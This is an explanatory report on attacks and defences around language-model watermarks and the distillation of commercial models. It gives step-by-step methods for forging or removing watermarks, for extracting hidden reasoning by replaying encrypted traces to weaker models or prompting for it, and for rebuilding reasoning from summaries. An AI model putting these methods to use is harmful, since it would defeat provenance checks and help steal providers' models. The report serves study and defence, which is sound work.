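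With the split key, the provider caught most careless forgeries. A careful attacker, who used the token scores to edit just enough to pass the provider's test without creating an obvious imbalance, still forged 45% of texts. When removing the mark by rephrasing, the careful attacker succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 81% for an attacker with no detector. A provider could therefore publish a yes-or-no detector with little extra risk of removal, but publishing token scores makes forgery far too easy.

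### Learning the lists from samples

An attacker without a detector can still learn much of what the key does. Jovanović and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the watermarking scheme and its settings, but not the key, and can query the marked model like any customer. This attacker sees only finished answers, whereas Nasery's attacker in the previous section estimated green lists from the stolen model's probabilities.

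1. The attacker sends the marked model 30,000 prompts and saves the answers.
2. The attacker gives the same prompts to an ordinary open model, which need not be related to the marked one.
3. For each token *T* and context *c*, meaning the few tokens before it, the attacker compares how often *T* follows *c* in the two sets of answers.
4. Each pair gets a score between 0 and 1 for how likely *T* is to be green after *c*.

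If *p*<sub>marked</sub> and *p*<sub>open</sub> are the two frequencies, the score is

$$s(T,c)=\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(T\mid c)}{p_{\text{open}}(T\mid c)},\,2\right)$$

when the ratio is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if "grey" follows "cold and" in 30% of marked answers but 15% of ordinary ones, the ratio is 2 and the score is 1. A word that is only 1.2 times as common scores 0.6.

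The attacker forges the mark by generating text with their own model and adding a bonus for tokens with high scores. They remove it by running a paraphrasing model and penalising those tokens.

The attack's main target was harder to attack than the original scheme because its lists depend on the previous three tokens. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, most combinations of three never appear in the samples. But the scheme, SelfHash, chooses each list using only one token, whichever of those three or the new token has the lowest hash value. The attack guesses which token that is and uses the much larger sample of texts that contain it. Without this and a related shortcut, the success rate of forgeries fell from about 80% to below 50%.

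The queries cost $42 at January 2024 prices, and using only 10,000 of them worked almost as well. More than 80% of the forged texts were well written and passed as marked under a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand. The attack could also put the owner's mark on harmful texts that the owner's model would have refused to write. The stolen lists improved removal even more. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the paraphrasing model removed the SelfHash mark at most 3% of the time alone and 76% to 90% of the time with the lists.

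A defender can make the lists depend equally on all three previous tokens. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, this lowered the success rate of forgery to between 54% and 77%. It also made the mark easier to remove, because changing one word now changes the lists for the next three. Paraphrasing without any stolen lists removed this version of the mark 71% to 92% of the time. Milis and colleagues found a larger difference in forgery with another type of watermark. Attackers who learned from samples forged most texts when the lists depended on two previous tokens, but at most 3% when they depended on three.

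A provider can also use several keys and choose one at random for each answer. A word that is green under one key is usually red under the others, so the attacker's counts mix several patterns, and each is harder to detect. Jovanović and colleagues report that forgery still succeeds against a server with multiple keys.

Extra keys also give unmarked text more chances to match by luck, because the detector has to try each key. With ten keys, the detection threshold must rise from 4 to about 4.5 to keep the same false-positive rate. An attacker can also ask the same question repeatedly and compare answers that carry different marks. Switching keys within a text weakens the mark more directly, because each key then affects fewer words. When Milis and colleagues used two keys this way in a green-list watermark, blindly replacing a tenth of the words removed the mark 34% of the time, compared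 with 9% for a single key.

### Attackers who don't know the method

In *Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference to remove watermarks from images, entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which method had produced the marks, and those in the "black-box" track didn't. The winning team removed over 95% of the marks. When it knew the method, it could design an attack for it. When it didn't, it had to do the extra work of sorting the images by the faint traces that the marks had left, which partly made up for the missing knowledge. It then used an image generator to redraw each group with suitable settings.

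*When There Is No Decoder* (2025) also considers an attacker who can't query the owner's decoder and doesn't know the hidden message or even its length. The attacks blur the image, redraw it using predicted edges, or retrain the image generator, which requires the generator's weights.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an attacker who knows neither the watermarking method nor the key can still remove any watermark, given two tools: a judge that rates how well an answer fits the prompt, and a way to make small random edits that often enough preserve the answer's quality.

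1. The attacker starts with the marked answer and deletes a short run of words.
2. A small open language model fills the gap.
3. If the judge rates the new version at least as highly as the original answer, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous version.
4. The attacker repeats this many times.

The altered text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay can use any other essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase.

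The proof treats the attack as a random walk among all the good answers to the prompt. After enough steps, the walk "mixes", meaning its position no longer depends on where it started. The starting text was the attacker's only connection to the key, because neither the judge nor the editing model uses the key. The final text is therefore independent of the key, like a text by someone who has never used the marked model, and the detector flags it only at its false-positive rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, the attack succeeds 999 times in a thousand. Lowering the rate to protect innocent writers also improves the attacker's chances.

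Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using GPT-3.5 and smaller scoring models as the judge. They then used GPT-4 to compare each result with the original. A strong preference for the new text scored +1, a strong preference for the original scored −1, and anything else scored 0.

| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
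| Green list, redrawn for each word | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Green list, fixed | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Keyed random choice of words | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The quality loss was small. The average z-scores for the two green-list schemes are just below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, so a fair number of texts probably remained above it. But a school could not use that threshold, because one honest student in twenty would be accused. At a threshold of 4, nearly all these texts should go undetected.

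Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections to the proof's assumptions. One is that some prompts, such as a set of equations to solve, have a single right answer, so the walk has no other good answer to move to. They reply that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because the model needs a choice of good answers to hide a signal in. Another objection is that an attacker may lack a good judge. They reply that checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and that judges will improve as models do. The marked model can also serve as the judge.

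The assumption that the walk mixes is harder to defend. Two good answers may be so different that every path of small edits between them passes through bad ones. For example, changing a mathematical proof into one that uses another method would require many intermediate versions that prove nothing. Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection by giving little weight to good answers that the model would almost never write, but two likely answers may still be separated by bad ones. The attacker may not need to get from one to the other if small edits can reach enough unmarked answers without passing through bad ones. The theorem also needs a limit on how many steps the walk takes to mix, and nobody knows that number for real essays. The experiments show that the scores of particular watermarks fall after a practical number of edits, which is weaker than showing that the text has become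 independent of the key.

An attacker may also need to keep the facts the same, for example when hiding the source of a news report or a contract. The judge then has to reject far more edits, which leaves fewer acceptable versions for the attacker to move between.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out "weak" watermarks, their term for those that resist only specified changes. A weak watermark can still keep AI text out of training data or catch people who make no effort to hide their use of AI.

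### SynthID in 2026

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. The text version, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate words from the model's predictions and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores derived from a secret key to decide each match. The winner tends to have high scores, and the detector checks whether the text contains more high-scoring words than unwatermarked text would.

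Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that new Claude models would use a version of Google's method to comply with European Union law. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Short texts, factual passages and code carry a weaker signal because they give the model fewer choices.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, access to its text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, along with some companies that must check their own output. According to the same page, even without an attack, text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. That change might take only one line of code.

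Restricting access to the detector does little to stop paraphrasing. When Milis and colleagues applied their split key to SynthID-Text, attackers who rephrased the text without any detector did better than those guided by the public one, because the provider's second test caught many of the guided attempts. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that one of SynthID-Text's scores, a plain average over the rounds of the tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. They also describe an attack that exploits this without access to the model's internals.

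For images, the public already has something close to a yes-or-no detector. People can upload a file to Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). *MarkNull* (2026) used Gemini's verdicts to test attacks on SynthID-Image, Google's image watermark. It reports that the watermark resisted one older attack but failed catastrophically against more advanced ones. The test used only 20 images, so even if an attack had succeeded on all of them, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

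A developer made a bolder claim in April 2026. AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* describes how the developer generated about 200 images with Gemini and averaged them until a faint repeated pattern became visible. Someone with that pattern could try to subtract it from a marked image or add it to an unmarked one. Google denied that the tool could systematically remove the watermark. The method needs no key or special access, so other researchers could settle the dispute by running the tool on a few thousand new images and counting how many Gemini still identifies as watermarked.

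## How do these defences fare against large-scale distillation of commercial language models?

Companies that sell access to large language models face rivals who send millions of queries and open new accounts after every ban. These rivals want to train their own models to reason, write software and use tools.

### The campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude models to train their own. By Anthropic's count, they sent over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax sent over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek's share was so small that it would probably have a negligible effect on whichever model it was used to train, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

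These totals come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an honest developer could easily exceed. A detector that examines one account at a time, as PRADA did with image queries, would have little evidence of distillation. The companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

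Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Others sent variations on one prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless on its own, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of them, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill. It traced the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses and request metadata. The post describes this evidence but doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't check it.

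In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI broadened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They advise American providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. But they report that the distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so an alteration has to be small enough to pass those checks and still large enough to spoil the training.

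Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the mid-2025 date would still be too early for distilling either American model.

DeepSeek rejected a similar accusation in 2025, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) mention in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its training data from the web would include some text written by AI.

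It is also unclear whether distillation is illegal. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. According to *how to catch a distilled model*, a post written after Anthropic's accusation, no specific law prohibits distillation, but the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. A provider might therefore have a claim for breach of contract, or over the fraudulent accounts, even if distillation itself is lawful.

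### Hiding the reasoning

Current models write out a long line of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Distillers want these traces because a student model can learn from them how to reach an answer. The main providers therefore hide the trace and return a summary of it with the answer.

Anthropic has measured how much summarising traces protects against distillation. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

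Attackers can recover the hidden text in several ways. The simplest is to ask for it, as some of DeepSeek's prompts did by telling Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A more technical attack exploits the way the service handles conversations. Because the service doesn't carry over earlier turns, the customer's program sends the whole conversation back with each new message, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. Javaheri and colleagues describe this attack, which uses a method that Panfilov and colleagues published in August 2026.

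1. The attacker asks a capable model a question and receives the answer, a summary and the encrypted reasoning.
2. The attacker attaches the encrypted reasoning to a new request to a weaker model from the same provider.
3. The service decrypts the reasoning so that the weaker model can use it.
4. The attacker's prompt persuades the weaker model to copy the reasoning out word for word.

The attacker never needs the encryption key. Javaheri and colleagues recovered traces without it from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, through Microsoft's Azure service. More than 99% of the traces matched the length the provider had reported for the hidden text, to within about 1% for Claude and within the provider's rounding for GPT-5 mini. Google had already blocked this method for Gemini.

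Real distillers do much the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated conversations so that the models output their protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company responds with two checks on any reasoning that a customer sends back. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, which the service uses to verify which model wrote the block and what came before it.

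The service first checks whether the current model may read the block, and silently removes the block from the request if it may not. Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of older models, but no older model can read Fable 5.1's. This restriction stops an attacker from passing a strong model's reasoning to a weaker one that is easier to trick.

The second check is whether anything before the block has changed, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. Without this check, an attacker could leave the reasoning in place and rewrite the conversation around it until the model repeated the reasoning. If the check fails, the service refuses the request or drops the reasoning, whichever the developer has chosen.

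Legitimate programs change earlier messages too. For example, if an application puts today's date in its instructions, a conversation that runs past midnight will fail the check, and the model may have to continue without its earlier reasoning. The same happens to programs that shorten old messages to save money or connect a new tool during a conversation. Developers have to rewrite these programs so that they only add to the end of a conversation.

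To soften the change, Anthropic at first enforced the second check by default only for accounts created from 31 August 2026, so a distiller with older accounts could avoid it. That exemption has ended for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, where the checks apply to all API accounts, according to an Anthropic help page. On these and two smaller models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can have it read. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned can therefore no longer carry saved conversations over to a new one.

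### A tenfold to hundredfold reduction

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

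The figure has two weaknesses as a measure of protection. Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, so the figure would also fall if distillers switched to a method that its detectors miss. The figure covers only reasoning tokens, but distillers also learn from the answers and summaries, which customers still receive.

According to 许, the reduction comes from three layers. The first is the checks on reused reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. The third deters repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours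 after their attacks began.

The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. That is low compared with the image-query detectors, but a service with a million honest requests could still block up to a thousand of them. Customers are also charged for blocked requests. This charge resembles the puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed, except that an honest customer who is wrongly blocked pays without getting an answer.

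Anthropic also says it has lost meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. It argues that a provider has little commercial reason to turn them away, because they are paying customers. If other providers don't do the same, distillers can move to a less protected model.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes defences that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in the company's own attack tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier turns fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's service also drops old reasoning if the customer edits an earlier message, and a classifier scans what the model sends to outside tools, since an attacker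 could have the model write its reasoning there. The tests cover only attacks that OpenAI thought of, and a distiller who sees which attempts fail can keep looking for others.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When a model works alone for a long time, the first sign that it has gone wrong is often in its reasoning, and a customer who can't read that reasoning may not notice the problem until after the damage is done.

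### Text that is worse to learn from

A provider could also leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, alters the model's choice of words so that a student model trained on the output gets worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. It is the text counterpart of MAD, which distorted an image classifier's scores.

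The provider doesn't have the thief's student, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ its error on mathematics. The provider nudges the weights slightly in the direction that makes the proxy worse at mathematics, then sees which next tokens *x* the worsened proxy favours more than before:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\,\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(x;\,\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

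If Δ is positive, training on that token pushes the proxy in the harmful direction. The provider then picks each token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where τ sets how random the text is and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose that τ = 1 and the teacher would choose "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "but", the probability of "but" rises to 57%. A reader might not notice a single change of this kind, but thousands of them should damage the student.

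These defences also damage the provider's answers. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, poisoning weak enough to leave the teacher nearly intact had no noticeable effect on a Llama student. The weakest setting that harmed the student cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%.

A provider could limit the damage by poisoning only the answers to suspected distillers, as the American agencies advise, but distillers could detect this by checking the quality of the answers. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of a set of problems and the poisoned version solves 72%. A distiller who knows the normal rate would need only about 300 problems with known answers, out of millions of queries, to notice the drop 95% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

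### What happens after distillation

Researchers usually test a defence like this by training a student on the protected text and immediately measuring its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a real thief would keep training the student. Companies that build reasoning models also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at questions with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The thief can do this without the provider's help or knowledge.

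They first compared the two kinds of training on small public models. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, except in the first row, where it was a smaller one.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
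| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The combination was best every time, so a capable thief would use both. The value of the stolen text is the difference between the last two columns, which is 6 to 7 percentage points for the Llama and Gemma students but at most 1.3 for the Qwen students.

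Distillation helps because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Suppose the student makes eight attempts at each question. If it solves a hard problem one time in a thousand, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.8%, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. If the stolen traces raise the student's rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to 34%. The traces don't have to make the student reliable, because RL does that afterwards.

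Javaheri and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Distillation minimises

$$\sum_x p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

which becomes large if the student gives a low probability to anything the teacher might write. The student therefore spreads its bets over many solutions, and some of the probability lands on wrong ones. A common form of RL minimises the same expression with the two models' roles swapped and an ideal teacher who prefers correct answers. That version penalises the student for writing anything wrong, so it removes many of the errors that distillation introduced, perhaps including those that a defence put there.

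### Antidistillation sampling under the longer test

They then poisoned the teacher's traces at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The thief in this test doesn't know about the defence and continues training with RL. They tested the smallest Qwen student and, at the two weaker strengths, a Llama student.

| Student trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
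|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stolen text | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Mild poisoning lowers the Qwen student's score by 7.3 points before RL, but this loss disappears after RL. Only the high setting does lasting damage, and at that setting the teacher loses 86% of its accuracy, which makes it too inaccurate to be useful.

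This is weaker evidence against the defence than the paper's title suggests. After RL, the Qwen student trained on clean traces scored only 0.3 points higher than one trained without stolen text, so the defence had little benefit to remove. The best evidence against the defence comes from Minerva, one of the three problem sets, where clean traces added 2.5 points and students trained on traces with low or mild poisoning kept nearly all of that gain.

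The Llama result suggests the opposite. Clean traces added 3.6 points, but both students trained on poisoned traces scored below the one that used RL alone, so the distiller would have done better to discard them. RL also widened the gap between clean and lightly poisoned traces from 1.4 points to 5.6. Javaheri and colleagues report this in an appendix. They accept that the defence can sometimes work, and suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. That would still be enough for a provider that poisons only the output it sends to suspected distillers.

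The experiments firmly support the criticism of the usual test, since accuracy straight after distillation was a poor predictor of the final result for both students. They don't settle whether antidistillation sampling fails in general.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from its summary

The same paper has stronger results against summaries, which the large providers actually use. The thief needs only what any customer receives.

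1. The thief sends the service about 8,000 mathematics questions and saves the answers and summaries.
2. A weak public model, the expander, turns each answer and summary back into a full line of reasoning. It doesn't have to match the hidden trace.
3. The thief trains a student on these reconstructions.
4. The student continues with RL.

A summary makes the expander's task easier, as a hint would, because it gives the expander the steps to take. The expander was an ordinary Llama model with three billion parameters and needed no special training. The attack is therefore much simpler than D-DAE or BESA, which trained generative networks to restore altered scores and feature vectors.

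With an open teacher, the student trained on reconstructed traces did worse immediately after distillation than one trained on the full traces, but after RL the gap had essentially closed on the two harder problem sets. The pattern was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which the replay attack supplied the full traces. No full traces were available for Gemini Flash 3.6. In a control, the student gained nothing from solutions that the expander wrote without seeing any summaries, so the useful information must have come from the summaries.

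On GSM8K, the easiest problem set, reconstructions from GPT-5 mini and Gemini produced slightly worse students. With the open teacher, a second round of distillation and RL corrected this kind of loss, but students trained on the full traces then did slightly better.

OpenAI's evidence appears to conflict with this. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained students on programming and defensive security work, and that students trained on exact traces still beat those trained on summaries after a light round of RL. Anthropic's 8.6-point gap on software tasks also supports hiding the traces, although Javaheri and colleagues object that the company's August risk report, like the academic studies, measured students without any RL.

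The length of the reasoning may explain much of the difference. In the main experiment's setting, half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's hidden traces were no longer than 175 tokens, about one paragraph, so a one-paragraph summary can keep nearly everything. Programming tasks can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, including failed attempts and corrections that a summary leaves out. OpenAI's students also seem to have trained on the summaries without an expander, and "light" RL may not have been enough to close the gap. A test with long traces, an expander and extended RL would show which explanation is right.

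Javaheri and colleagues tested these attacks only on mathematics and with student models of up to three billion parameters, far smaller than those a rival company would train. They still conclude that no defence applied to single answers is likely to stop distillation if the answers stay useful. A researcher and a distiller may both ask for the steps of a proof, and removing steps would harm them equally. Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for narrow subjects, where a provider can refuse to answer altogether. Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated one distiller who wanted those skills.

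They are more hopeful about examining many related queries together, but admit that it is hard to tell which queries are related when attackers use many accounts. Such detection would also cover rivals who never train on the model's text, against whom hidden traces and poisoned wording are no use. DeepSeek, for instance, had Claude grade answers, apparently to use the grades as the reward in RL.

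### A watermark that the student inherits

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove it afterwards. If its text carries a green-list watermark, a student model trained on enough of that text learns to favour the green-list words, so the student's own output carries the watermark even though nobody added it.

Suppose a quarter of all tokens are green and the student uses them 30% of the time. The provider would find about 3,000 green tokens in 10,000 tokens of the student's output instead of 2,500, which gives a *z*-score of 11.5.

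Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether an attacker can keep the distilled knowledge but remove the watermark. The attacker has the student model but not the watermark key, and infers the watermark's rules by comparing the student's word choices before and after training on the stolen text. Nasery and colleagues used a similar comparison against statistical fingerprints.

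The thief can use these rules before or after training. Targeted paraphrasing rewrites the stolen text with another model while steering it away from the suspected green words, and a new student then trains on the result. Neutralisation leaves the marked student as it is and corrects its word choices as it writes. If *s*(*x* | *c*) is the student's score for token *x* in context *c*, and *ĝ* estimates how green that token is, the corrected score is

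$$s'(x\mid c)=s(x\mid c)-\delta\,\hat g(x\mid c)$$

where δ sets the strength of the correction. Pan and colleagues found that both methods thoroughly removed the inherited mark in their tests. Neutralisation also preserved what the student had learned and took little extra computation.

A provider can make neutralisation less effective by collecting more text. If neutralisation reduced the green share from 30% to 26%, a test on 1,000 tokens would show nothing unusual, but a test on 100,000 tokens would give a *z*-score of about 7. Neutralisation also works only while the thief controls how the student generates text. If the thief published the student's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their models, anyone could run it without the correction and detect the watermark. A thief who plans to publish would have to remove the watermark from the training text, or train another student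 on the corrected output.

The attack on summaries may remove much of the watermark by accident, because the expander generates new wording for the training text. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that rewording without knowledge of the watermark's rules removes it less reliably than targeted paraphrasing, so some trace could remain.

Finding a provider's watermark in another company's model wouldn't prove a distillation campaign. Customers post watermarked text on the web, and a company that trains on web pages will collect some of it without querying the provider. The provider would need to know how strong a watermark such a company's model normally picks up before it could call a stronger one evidence of theft.
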